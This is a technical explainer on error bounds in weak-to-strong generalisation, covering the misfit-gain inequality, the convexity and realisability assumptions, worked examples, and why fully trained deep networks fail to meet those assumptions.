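# Error bounds for a student model trained on another model's labels: the convexity assumptions and why deep networks may not satisfy them

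## The setting: a student that sees only another model's labels

A student model learns from the outputs of another model, its teacher, instead of from labels supplied by people or measurements. Some of the teacher's labels are wrong, and the student learns from these along with the correct ones. Error bounds for student models are theorems that limit how far the student's predictions can be from the truth, given the teacher's error and how much the two models disagree. Some of these theorems guarantee that the student will be more accurate than its teacher. The best-known ones assume convexity, which means that the average of any two functions the student could have learned is also a function it could have learned. A deep network trained in all its layers does not satisfy this assumption.

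Developers increasingly use learned models to label data and then train more capable models on that data, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*.

### The two stages

First, a developer trains the teacher on examples with true labels. The teacher then labels new inputs, and the student trains only on those inputs and the teacher's labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, specify that these inputs come from a held-out set whose true labels were not used to train the teacher. If the teacher labelled its own training examples, it could partly reproduce memorised answers, and the student would then get better labels than the teacher can produce on new inputs.

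Take an invented town where flats sell, on average, for 4,000 euros per square metre. They come in three equally common sizes. The teacher is a crude price table with one entry per size, which an estate agent has filled in from a handful of past sales, so its entries are somewhat off. The agent then uses the table to price thousands of unsold flats and fits the student, a straight line relating price to floor area, to those prices. In thousands of euros:

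| Floor area | Target | Teacher's label | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m² | 160 | 176 | 166 |
| 60 m² | 240 | 226 | 246 |
| 80 m² | 320 | 336 | 326 |

The target, g, is the true function that both models are meant to approximate, here the average price for each size. A model's risk is its average loss against the target on new inputs. With squared loss, the risk of f is d(f,g), the mean of (f(x) − g(x))² over inputs x. The teacher, t, is off by 16, 14 and 16, so its risk is d(t,g) = (256 + 196 + 256)/3 = 236. The student, s, is too high by 6 everywhere, so its risk is d(s,g) = 36. The gain is the teacher's risk minus the student's, which is 200 here.

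Misfit is the average loss between the student's predictions and the teacher's, d(s,t). Their predictions differ by 10, 20 and 10, so the misfit is (100 + 400 + 100)/3 = 200, the same as the gain. The two are related because the projection theorem makes the misfit a lower bound on the gain in settings like this one. Unlike the gain, the misfit can be computed from the two models alone, without the true prices.

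The student's function class is the set of functions it can represent by varying its trainable parameters, here all straight lines. Realisability is the assumption that the target belongs to that class. It holds in this example because a price of 4,000 euros per square metre gives a straight line. It would fail if large flats sold at a discount per square metre, because the target would no longer be straight. The teacher's table is not a straight line, but *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), which proves the best-known of the bounds, does not require the teacher to belong to the student's class.

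The student has kept the uniform 6 in the teacher's error and lost the zigzag around it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a student inherits the components of the teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

The literature calls the teacher "weak" and the student "strong," but strength in these theorems isn't a matter of size, so the student can be the less flexible model, as it is here. Charikar and colleagues compared networks by their representations, the vectors of features that a network's earlier layers compute from an input. When they made the data for learning those representations scarce, a two-layer network learned better ones than an eight-layer network, and the two effectively swapped roles.

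### Errors that more data cannot remove

Pricing another ten thousand flats would not reduce the remaining error of 6, because every flat of 60 square metres gets the label 226. If the agent had instead copied out true average prices with independent errors, as often too high as too low, the errors would cancel and the fitted line would approach the target as the list grew.

For yes-or-no labels (say, whether a flat sells within a month) there is an exact version of this. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the classical result, which Angluin and Laird proved in 1988. Let each true label flip independently with the same probability η, below one half, and take a classifier that is wrong on a fraction R of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: the label is intact and the classifier is wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or the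 label has flipped and the classifier is right, with probability η(1 − R). The sum is

η + (1 − 2η)R.

A classifier's expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels rises with its true error rate R, so the noise leaves the ranking of classifiers unchanged. With a fifth of the labels flipped, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 15% disagree with the labels 23% and 29% of the time. The noise does shrink the differences between classifiers, so detecting them takes more examples. For a finite class that contains the target, the number of examples Diochnos gives as sufficient grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels flipped. That is about 2.8 times the noiseless number at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

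When the labels come from a trained teacher, ranking students by their agreement with the labels can put a copy of the teacher above the true function. If the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, an exact copy never disagrees with the labels, while the true function disagrees with them as often as the teacher is wrong. Diochnos points out that a model producing labels for another can be systematically biased on parts of the domain and wrong there more than half the time. Drawing more labels from such a region only adds evidence for the false answer.

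Real labelling models concentrate their errors on particular instances. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared ten independent rounds of uniform noise with ten rounds of errors based on a language model. The uniform noise showed no preference among instances, while the language model's errors repeatedly fell on the same ones, which tended to be those a trained model was most uncertain about. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested how the type of error affects a student when label accuracy is held fixed. Students trained on labels with random flips ended well above the accuracy of those labels, while students that could reproduce their teacher's errors barely improved on the teacher.

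Burns and colleagues also say that with infinite training data, naively fitting a weak teacher's labels should give perfect imitation and no gain. This is true if the student's function class contains the teacher. The straight line in the flats example can't imitate its teacher perfectly, because no line passes through 176, 226 and 336. So a gain has to come from a restriction on the student, either on how far training is allowed to fit the labels or on the functions the student can represent, which is where the convexity assumption applies.

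### Three properties called convexity

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Three objects in this subject can be convex, and they are easy to confuse.

For a fixed true answer, squared loss is a parabola in the model's prediction, so it is convex. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log q when the model gives probability q to the correct answer, and this is also convex in q.

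The training objective is the average loss over the training set, as a function of the model's parameters. When it is convex, every local minimum is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum with higher loss.

Charikar and colleagues call a function class convex if, for any f and g in the class and any λ between 0 and 1, the class contains a function h with h(z) = λf(z) + (1 − λ)g(z) at every z. This property does not depend on the loss. The functions in the class need not be convex themselves. For example, the set of all functions on the real line is convex, even though it includes non-convex functions.

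| Student | Loss convex in the prediction | Objective convex in the parameters | Class a convex set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, squared loss | yes | yes | yes |
| Logistic classifier, cross-entropy | yes | yes | no |
| Full network, either loss | yes | no | no |

A linear head is a final linear layer trained on a frozen representation z. It outputs w·z for some weight vector w. The average of two such heads' outputs is the output of the head whose weight vector is the average of theirs, so the class of linear heads on z is convex.

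Logistic classifiers do not form a convex set, which is easy to miss because their training objective is convex. A logistic classifier passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Suppose two of them estimate, from the asking price, the probability that a flat will sell within a month. One drops from near-certainty to almost nothing around 200,000 euros, the other around 300,000. Their average falls to about one half around 200,000, stays there, and falls again around 300,000. A single logistic curve in the price falls only once, without levelling off halfway, so the average lies outside the class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trace the problem to the S-shaped curve, since the linear scores that go into it form a convex set and the probabilities that come out do not.

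When all of a network's layers are trained, the objective is typically not convex in the weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another and pass through nonlinear activation functions. The class of functions the network can represent is not convex either. For example, a network with a single hidden ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, can represent both max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Their average is |x|/2, which slopes on both sides of its kink. A single ReLU unit is always flat on one side, so representing the average takes a second unit.

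Adding units to the architecture does not remove the problem. In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved that for a fully connected network of any fixed size with at least one hidden layer, the functions it can represent form a convex set only if the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh are not. The proof counts linearly independent functions. In a convex set, every member is joined to all the others by straight lines that stay inside the set. The set of functions a network can represent contains at most as many linearly independent members with that property as the network has parameters. But shifting the input of a network with a non-polynomial activation produces infinitely many linearly independent functions, so the set cannot be convex.

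Petersen and colleagues show that, for the same three activations, the class is not even nearly convex in the worst case. No matter how large a distance we choose, some averages of functions in the class lie farther than that from every function in the class. Scaling up a network's output gives another function in the class, so the gaps scale up as well. The result gives little information about how large the gaps are among functions a trained network would plausibly reach. It also doesn't cover transformers, though there is no obvious reason why attention layers would restore convexity.

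The main theorems require the third property, a convex function class. Their proofs compare the trained student with mixtures of itself and the target, which must be functions the student could have chosen. A convex training objective helps an algorithm find the best-fitting student but gives no information about where that student lies relative to the target. Charikar and colleagues state that their theorems do not apply when the class is not convex, although their experiments with non-convex classes gave results consistent with the theory.

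### Where the question came from, and what an answer would be worth

The two-stage procedure began as a way to save computation. Starting in the mid-2000s, researchers working on model compression ran unlabelled data through a large model, often an ensemble, and trained a compact model on the outputs. Knowledge distillation developed the idea in the following decade. The student was usually smaller than the teacher, and the goal was to lose little of the teacher's accuracy.

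In 2023, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the teacher smaller than the student. They used a small language model to represent human supervisors and a much larger one to represent future systems whose work people cannot reliably check, and they called it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student outperformed its weaker teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also uses the weak model as a stand-in for humans.

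In the situation that these experiments imitate, nobody has the true labels, so nobody can measure the gain. But the misfit can be computed from the two models' predictions on held-out inputs, so a theorem that the gain is at least as large as the misfit would give a lower bound on the gain without true labels. This would be a limited assurance, because a student can improve greatly on a poor teacher and still be poor, and risk is an average, which can hide bad errors on rare inputs. When the misfit is zero, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

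The assurance also depends on its assumptions, as an example from Li and Cai shows. Let an input consist of three fair coin flips u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1, and let the teacher compute 2u + z + v. The student can represent only combinations of u and z, so its best fit to the teacher is 2u + z, and the misfit is 1. If the target is ½u + v, the student loses the v term, which the teacher had right, and the gain is −1. If the target is −½u − v, the gain is +3. The inputs, the teacher and the student are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can show even whether the student has improved on the teacher. Realisability excludes both targets, because they contain v, which the student cannot represent. When realisability holds, the gain for this kind of student equals the misfit exactly. But unlabelled data cannot confirm realisability either, because it is a claim about the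 target.

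## Squared loss and a convex class: the student as a projection of the teacher

The equality between gain and misfit is a special case of an inequality that Charikar and colleagues proved for models that predict real numbers and train on squared loss. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- the student's function class is convex;
- the target belongs to that class (realisability);
- training finds the function in the class with the smallest misfit, averaged over the whole distribution of inputs and not just over a sample.

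Under these assumptions,

d(s,g) ≤ d(t,g) − d(s,t).

The student's risk is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. Since the misfit is never negative, the student is on average never worse than its teacher, and it is strictly better unless the two agree on essentially every input. A second theorem, for finite samples and for targets slightly outside the class, gives the same inequality with extra error terms.

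The theorem assumes almost nothing about the teacher, which can be a network of any architecture, a price table or a list of random numbers. The teacher's errors can be large and systematic.

A linear head on a frozen representation satisfies the convexity assumption, however deep and nonlinear the frozen layers are. Realisability is harder for such a student to satisfy, because the target has to be exactly a linear function of features that the network learned in pretraining for other purposes.

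### The proof

At every input, the gap between target and teacher is the gap between target and student plus the gap between student and teacher:

g − t = (g − s) + (s − t).

Squaring both sides and averaging over inputs gives

d(t,g) = d(s,g) + d(s,t) + 2E[(g − s)(s − t)],

where E stands for the average over inputs. This identity holds for any three functions, whether or not anyone trained them. If the last term is not negative, the theorem follows, so the rest of the proof is about the sign of that term.

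Take a function a little closer to the target than the student is:

s_λ = s + λ(g − s), with λ between 0 and 1.

This is the weighted average (1 − λ)s + λg. The target g is in the class by realisability, so s_λ is in the class by convexity. Training could have chosen s_λ and chose s, which means that s_λ has at least as large a misfit: d(s_λ,t) ≥ d(s,t). Expanding the square again,

d(s_λ,t) = d(s,t) + 2λE[(g − s)(s − t)] + λ²d(s,g).

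The last two terms together therefore cannot be negative. Dividing them by 2λ and rearranging gives

E[(g − s)(s − t)] ≥ −(λ/2)·d(s,g).

This is true for every λ above zero. As λ shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches zero, so the left-hand side cannot be negative, which completes the proof.

The step towards the target has to be small. Setting λ = 1 compares the student with the target itself, and the identity then yields only d(t,g) ≥ d(s,t). This means the misfit is at most the teacher's risk, but it doesn't show that the student has improved on the teacher. Suppose a non-convex class contained the function a tenth of the way from s to g but none between it and s. The same algebra would give 0.9·d(s,g) ≤ d(t,g) − d(s,t), which is slightly weaker than the theorem. Convexity allows arbitrarily short steps. The bound fails for some small ReLU networks, which lack such steps.

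The proof applies convexity to only one pair of functions, the student and the target. It would also work for a non-convex class that contained the line segment from the target to each of its other members. This helps only to a limited extent with networks, because Petersen and colleagues showed that a network's class has at most as many linearly independent functions that could serve as such a target as the network has parameters.

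Mathematicians knew the inequality long before anyone applied it to students and teachers. The student is the function in its class closest to the teacher, which makes it the projection of the teacher onto the class. *Subspace methods for min-max problems* (2026), a paper about optimisation algorithms, proves the inequality in a few lines as a classical property of projections onto closed convex sets. Projecting a point onto such a set reduces its squared distance to every member of the set by at least the square of the distance the point moved.

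This explains how a student can improve without any information about which function is the target, because the student is at least as close as the teacher to every function in the class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that exactly one function has the smallest misfit if the class is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If the class isn't closed, a student whose misfit is close enough to the smallest possible value satisfies the inequality up to an arbitrarily small error.

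### An example with two inputs

Suppose there are only two inputs, equally likely, so each function can be written as a pair of values. The target is (2, 2) and the teacher is (3, 0). The student can represent only constant functions, and the constant closest to the teacher is 1.5, the average of the teacher's two labels.

The teacher is off by 1 on one input and by 2 on the other, so its risk is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The student is off by 0.5 on both inputs, so its risk is 0.25. The student differs from the teacher by 1.5 on both, so the misfit is 2.25. The teacher's risk therefore equals the student's risk plus the misfit (2.5 = 0.25 + 2.25). The table adds two variations.

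| Student's class | Teacher | Student | Teacher's risk | Student's risk | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constants | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Constants of at least 1.8 | (3, 0) | (1.8, 1.8) | 2.5 | 0.04 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| All constants | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we restrict the constants to 1.8 or more, the class is still convex and still contains the target. The student becomes 1.8 instead of 1.5, and the gain now exceeds the misfit by 2E[(g − s)(s − t)] = 0.12. The student benefits because the restriction adds correct information about the target.

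The teacher (3, 3) is a constant function, so the student copies it and has the same risk, 1. The teacher (3, 0) is less accurate, with a risk of 2.5, but its student is better, with a risk of 0.25. For students with linear heads and realisable targets, results by Li and Cai imply that if we know only the teacher's risk, the student's risk can be anything from zero up to the teacher's.

All of these quantities are averages over one distribution of inputs, the same in training and in use. Suppose the teacher is (2, 0), which is right on one input and off by 2 on the other. The student then predicts 1 for both. Its risk is 1 and the teacher's is 2, as the theorem allows, but the student is off by 1 on the input that the teacher labelled correctly. If 90% of the inputs in later use are like that one, the teacher's average squared error is 0.4, while the student's is still 1.

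### Linear heads and the errors they inherit

When the student is a linear head with no limits on its weights, any class that contains s and g also contains s − λ(g − s), which is a step from s away from the target. This function can't have a smaller misfit than s either, so the same argument shows that E[(g − s)(s − t)] cannot be positive. It is therefore zero, and the gain equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues trained linear heads in their main experiments, which helps to explain why they found the gain to be "more or less exactly the misfit" when the theorem guarantees only that the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

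The equality comes with an exact account of which errors the student inherits. Let e = t − g be the teacher's error, and split it into two parts, e = p + q. Here p is the function in the student's class that lies closest to e, and q is what remains. The average product of q with any function in the class is zero. The teacher is then g + p + q, and since g is already in the class, the closest function to the teacher is g + p. This is the student, so

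- the student's risk is E[p²];
- the misfit, and therefore the gain, is E[q²];
- the teacher's risk is E[p²] + E[q²].

Li and Cai call p the transmitted error and q the filtered error. For the flats, p is the uniform error of 6 and q is the zigzag around it. If the price table had been 20 too low for small flats, correct for medium ones and 20 too high for large ones, its errors would have lain on a straight line, and the student would have reproduced them in full.

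The projection removes whatever part of the teacher's function the student class cannot represent, whether that part is right or wrong. Under realisability, the student class contains the true function, so whatever the projection removes must be error.

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trace the inherited errors to the features of the two models. They point out that Charikar and colleagues' analysis leaves out the teacher's representation. In Xue and colleagues' setting, the teacher, like the student, is a linear model on frozen features. The teacher fails to learn the part of the target that its main features do not capture, and the student inherits as much of that error as its own main features can express.

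In the worked example, the target y follows a standard normal distribution. The teacher has one informative feature, a mixture in which y contributes 60% of the variance and independent noise z contributes the rest. The student's informative feature is y itself. With enough data, the teacher learns to predict about 0.6y + 0.49z, so its error is −0.4y + 0.49z and its risk is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student can represent y but not z, so when trained on the teacher's labels it learns to predict about 0.6y. This removes the noise but keeps the teacher's −0.4y error, which leaves a risk of 0.16. A student trained on true labels would have almost no error, because its feature is the target.

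Both models in this example also have a very large number of uninformative features. The student uses them to fit the teacher's labels, including the noise, almost perfectly on the training inputs, but this barely affects its predictions for new inputs. The misfit on the training inputs would be close to zero, which would suggest that the student had gained nothing. On new inputs the misfit is about 0.24, which matches the gain. Estimating the gain from the misfit therefore requires inputs the student did not train on.

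The split into p and q also raises a problem for the idea that students should be large. Suppose the target is already a linear function of the student's features, and a developer adds more features. The larger class still contains the target, but it can represent at least as much of the teacher's error as before, so the student's risk stays the same or rises. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises misfit-based analyses for often assuming realisability without explaining why a gain usually requires a larger student. A plausible reply is that large pretrained models are more likely to have features from which the target can be computed linearly, but the theorem assumes the student has such features, so it cannot explain why larger models would be more likely to have them.

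### Students that do not fit as closely as they can

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the training objective, and a student trained this way is generally not the projection of its teacher. Li and Cai give an example with a single input, where a function is just a number. The target is 1 and the class contains all numbers. The student's prediction s minimises (s − t)² + s², where t is the teacher's label, so s is half of t. If the teacher is perfect, its label is 1 and its risk is 0, while the student predicts ½ and has a risk of ¼. The gain is therefore −¼, even though the class is convex and contains the target. If the teacher's label is 2 instead, the student predicts 1, which is correct.

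The theorem is consistent with both outcomes. A penalised student is also the projection of its teacher onto a smaller convex set, the functions whose penalty is no larger than the student's own. With the perfect teacher, this set runs from −½ to ½, so the target lies outside it and realisability fails. With the teacher that outputs 2, the set runs from −1 to 1 and contains the target, and the gain of 1 equals the misfit. Because the set depends on the teacher's labels, a developer cannot tell from the student's architecture whether it contains the target. Li and Cai prove that, among training rules whose output depends linearly on the labels, only exact projection removes the cross term for every possible target and teacher.

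### Measuring the gain and choosing a teacher

Under the theorem's assumptions, a developer without true labels can use the misfit on fresh inputs as a lower bound on the gain. For an unrestricted linear head, the misfit equals the gain. In that case the student's risk is the teacher's risk minus the misfit, so calculating it also requires the teacher's risk, which the developer cannot measure from unlabelled inputs alone.

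Realisability determines how much each student improves on its teacher but not which student is better, which matters when there are several teachers to choose from. In a realisable version of Li and Cai's example with three coin flips u, z and v, one teacher computes 2u + z + v, another computes −2u + z − v, and the student can represent combinations of u and z. The misfit is 1 whichever teacher the student learns from. If the target is ½u, both gains are also 1, but the first teacher's student has a risk of 3.25 and the second teacher's student has a risk of 7.25. If the target is −½u, the gains are unchanged and the two risks swap.

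A developer who has some true labels can use them to choose between students. Li and Cai study students that learn from a weighted combination of several teachers' labels, and find that the number of true labels needed to choose good weights grows with the number of teachers, not with the number of features in the student's representation. Charikar and colleagues propose a simpler rule, picking the student for which the teacher's risk minus the misfit is smallest. For unrestricted linear heads and realisable targets, that difference equals the student's risk, so the rule picks the student with the lowest risk. But the rule requires knowing the teacher's risk, and a developer with enough true labels to measure it could usually test the students on those labels directly.

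*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) sums up the theorem as "the larger the misfit, the larger the improvement". This is correct for unrestricted linear heads, but the improvement is measured relative to the teacher, so it can grow because the teacher is worse and not because the student is better. In the example with two inputs, replacing the teacher (3, 0) with (5, −2) raises the teacher's risk from 2.5 to 12.5, and the misfit and the gain both rise from 2.25 to 12.25. The student still predicts 1.5, with the same risk of 0.25, because the projection removes all of the added error.

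Charikar and colleagues ask how to obtain teachers that have a large misfit with the student, a question they call perhaps counterintuitive. Looking for a large misfit is sensible if the candidate teachers have equal risk, because more filtered error then means less transmitted error. If their risks differ, it can lead to a bad choice. In an example that adds numbers to a construction by Li and Cai, one teacher has a transmitted error of 4 and a filtered error of 5, while another has 0.1 and 1. Choosing by misfit selects the first teacher and gives a student with a risk of 4, whereas the second would give a risk of 0.1. The ratio between these two risks can be made arbitrarily large.

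The theorem concerns the misfit that remains after training has made the misfit as small as the class allows, so it does not cover a student trained to disagree with its teacher. In the two-input example, a student that predicted −5 for both inputs would have a misfit of 44.5 with the teacher (3, 0) and a risk of 49. Charikar and colleagues remark that under their assumptions any misfit is "in the correct direction", but a student trained to disagree is no longer a projection of its teacher and has no such guarantee. Burns and colleagues did obtain better students by adding loss terms that reduced agreement with the teacher, but those students were classifiers, and the theorem for squared loss gives no reason to expect that reducing agreement would help in general.

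## Finite data and targets the student cannot represent

The projection theorem assumes that the target belongs to the student's class and that training finds the smallest misfit over the whole distribution of inputs. In practice, a pretrained network's features rarely allow a perfect linear fit to a new task, and the student trains on a finite set of labels. Charikar and colleagues proved a second theorem that relaxes both assumptions but still requires the class to be convex.

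Let ε be the lowest risk that any function in the student's class attains, so that ε = 0 under realisability. The student, now written ŝ, minimises its average squared difference from the teacher on n random inputs, and all the functions involved take values in a bounded range. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those inputs,

d(ŝ,g) ≤ d(t,g) − d(ŝ,t) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)).

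C measures the complexity of the student's class, and for a linear head it is roughly the number of features. The O notation hides constant factors. The last three terms account for a target outside the class, a finite sample and an unlucky sample, and they reduce the guaranteed gain by their total.

### Where the extra terms come from

Let g′ be the function in the class that lies closest to the target. The projection theorem applies to g′, because g′ is in the class:

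d(s,g′) ≤ d(t,g′) − d(s,t).

The proof then has to replace g′ by g on both sides. The triangle inequality holds for root-mean-square distances but not for mean squared differences, so replacing g′ by g changes any root-mean-square distance by at most √ε. The squared distance can change by more than ε. For example, if the target misses the class by ε = 0.01 and a function is at distance 1 from g′, its distance from g can be 1.1, which raises the risk from 1 to 1.21.

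For linear heads this cost is real and not a by-product of the proof. Write r = g − g′ for the part of the target that the student cannot represent. A formula from Li and Cai gives, for an unrestricted linear head with the smallest possible misfit,

gain = misfit − 2E[r(t − s)].

The last term can be positive or negative, with a size of up to 2√(ε × misfit). In the example with three coin flips, the teacher computes 2u + z + v, the student learns 2u + z, and the misfit is 1. If the target is ½u + 0.1v, ε is 0.01 and the gain is 0.8. Changing the target to ½u − 0.1v leaves ε the same but raises the gain to 1.2. Such a student is certain to beat its teacher if the misfit is more than 4ε. Checking this requires an upper limit on ε, which unlabelled data cannot provide.

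The terms that contain n come from uniform convergence. Training picks the function that fits the sampled labels best, so its misfit on the sample tends to be lower than its misfit on new inputs. A uniform convergence argument bounds the difference between the two for every function in the class, and therefore for whichever one training picks. For most classes with a fixed number of parameters, the bound is of order √(C/n), plus √(log(1/δ)/n) to account for unlucky samples. The misfit of ŝ on new inputs therefore exceeds that of s, the exact projection, by at most about this amount.

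The proof needs more than this, because two functions with nearly the same misfit could still be far apart. Convexity rules that out. Putting ŝ in the place of the target in the projection inequality gives

d(ŝ,s) ≤ d(ŝ,t) − d(s,t),

so the mean squared difference between ŝ and s is also of order √(C/n). The last step replaces s by ŝ in the bound on the risk. It uses the triangle inequality again, which takes another square root and produces the fourth root.

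Without convexity, a small sampling error can lead to a very different student. Suppose the student class contains only the constants −1 and 1, and the teacher always outputs 0.01. The constants' mean squared errors against the teacher are about 1.02 and 0.98, but the mean squared difference between the two constants is 4.

### How large the terms are

Suppose that all labels lie between 0 and 1 and that every hidden constant equals one. Then ε = 0.01 is enough to produce an extra term of 0.1, which is large because predicting 0.5 for every input has a risk of at most 0.25.

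For a linear head on 768 features, the complexity term falls to 0.1 at about 7.7 million labels. Halving it to 0.05 takes 16 times as many labels, about 123 million. The term for unlucky samples is smaller, about 0.025 at 95% confidence and 7.7 million labels.

| Teacher's labels | (768/n)^(1/4) | (768/n)^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 1 million | 0.17 | 0.028 |
| 7.7 million | 0.10 | 0.010 |
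| 123 million | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The last column shows what a sharper argument would probably give. According to *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), with squared loss and a convex class, the excess loss from finite data can fall as 1/n, even when the function that produces the labels lies outside the class. If Charikar and colleagues' proof used that rate for the misfit, the fourth root would become a square root, and 77,000 labels would be enough to bring the term down to 0.1. For non-convex classes, no such rate holds uniformly for a student that simply minimises its training loss.

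### Why the complexity term fails for a whole network

A linear head on 768 features has at most 769 parameters, while a network with all its layers trained can have billions. The proof measures the complexity of a function class by its Rademacher complexity. Each of the n inputs gets a random label of +1 or −1, and the measure is the highest correlation that any function in the class achieves with those labels, averaged over many random assignments. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, a result near zero means that the class cannot fit noise, and a result of 1 means that it can fit any labels.

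In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in the CIFAR10 image dataset with random ones and left the training settings unchanged. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The same network trained on the true labels reached test accuracies of 86% to 89%, depending on the settings. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is about 1, which makes the resulting bound trivial. If C/n is about 1 in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, that bound is trivial too, because its complexity term is about 1 and the risk cannot exceed 1 when all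 values lie between 0 and 1.

One response was to count only the networks that training is likely to reach, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, evaluated bounds of this kind on five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved farther from their starting values with more data. Larger training batches made this growth less severe.

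Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that restricting the class further would not always help. In one experiment, a wide two-layer network learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. It did well on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. The network misclassified every point in this altered set, although the set has the same distribution as an ordinary training set. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all training sets and for every network that training might produce, so it has to allow for a network with low true error that is wrong on every example in such a set. The argument applies to bounds that limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions, as the usual ones do. It does not settle whether uniform convergence would work for networks trained with explicit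 regularisation such as weight decay.

Later work has not fixed the general approach. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from the failure of bounds over the whole parameter space and instead studies sets of parameters that depend on the training data. Some bounds for particular language models are informative. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts roughly 10,000 active features instead of about a billion parameters. For GPT-2 Small, it obtains a bound of 14.8 bits on the loss, compared with 15.6 bits for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.4. Even if a count of 10,000 could replace C, reducing the complexity term to 0.1 would take 100 million labels, and the network's class would still not be convex.

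A very large class is a problem even when it is convex. If it contains the teacher, the smallest possible misfit is zero. A student trained on finite data will usually still differ from the teacher on new inputs, but all of that misfit is sampling error. The theorem's allowance for sampling error is larger than the misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee that the student improves on the teacher.

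### The experiments with linear heads

Charikar and colleagues tested their theorems first on synthetic data. A random five-layer ReLU network turned eight input numbers into 16 features, and each target was a random linear function of those features. Teachers and students were linear heads on 16 features of their own, which came from three set-ups:

- The student had the target's own features, and the teacher had features from a two-layer network pretrained on ten other tasks with 2,000 examples each.
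- Both models had pretrained features, from a two-layer network for the teacher and an eight-layer network for the student.
- Both had noisy copies of the target's feature network, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each of the student's weights and 0.05 on each of the teacher's.

For each of 100 new targets, the teacher trained on 2,000 true labels and the student on 2,000 of the teacher's labels. Both risks and the misfit were measured on a fresh sample of 2,000 inputs. In all three set-ups, the gain almost equalled the misfit.

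In the first set-up, the target is realisable and the head is linear, so only finite samples or incomplete training can cause a departure from equality. In the other two, near-equality shows that the term 2E[r(t − s)] was small, which is evidence about the quality of the student's features. None of the three tests the inequality itself very strongly. A better test would use a student whose class is convex but restricted, such as heads with a limit on the size of their weights, because the gain can then exceed the misfit.

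The experiments on molecules did not guarantee realisability. The student was a linear head on MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer with 768 features that its developers had pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. The teachers were linear heads on two-layer transformers with between 8 and 96 features, pretrained for two epochs. The tasks were to predict physical properties, such as solubility, in the ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop datasets. Charikar and colleagues report that the misfit accurately characterised the gain here too. They also report largely the same trend in two sets of language tasks, scoring pupils' essays and rating French reviews of public services.

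Charikar and colleagues' results for the molecules allow a closer check. Under the projection theorem, the student's risk is at most the teacher's risk minus the misfit. The table compares this "bound" with the student's measured risk, averaged over three ways of splitting each dataset.

| Teacher's features | Lipop bound | Lipop risk | ESOL bound | ESOL risk | FreeSolv bound | FreeSolv risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
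| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 | −0.25 | 1.52 | 2.91 | 3.84 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 | −0.36 | 1.46 | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | −0.30 | 1.66 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 4.86 | 7.36 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 9.51 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 6.76 | 10.45 |

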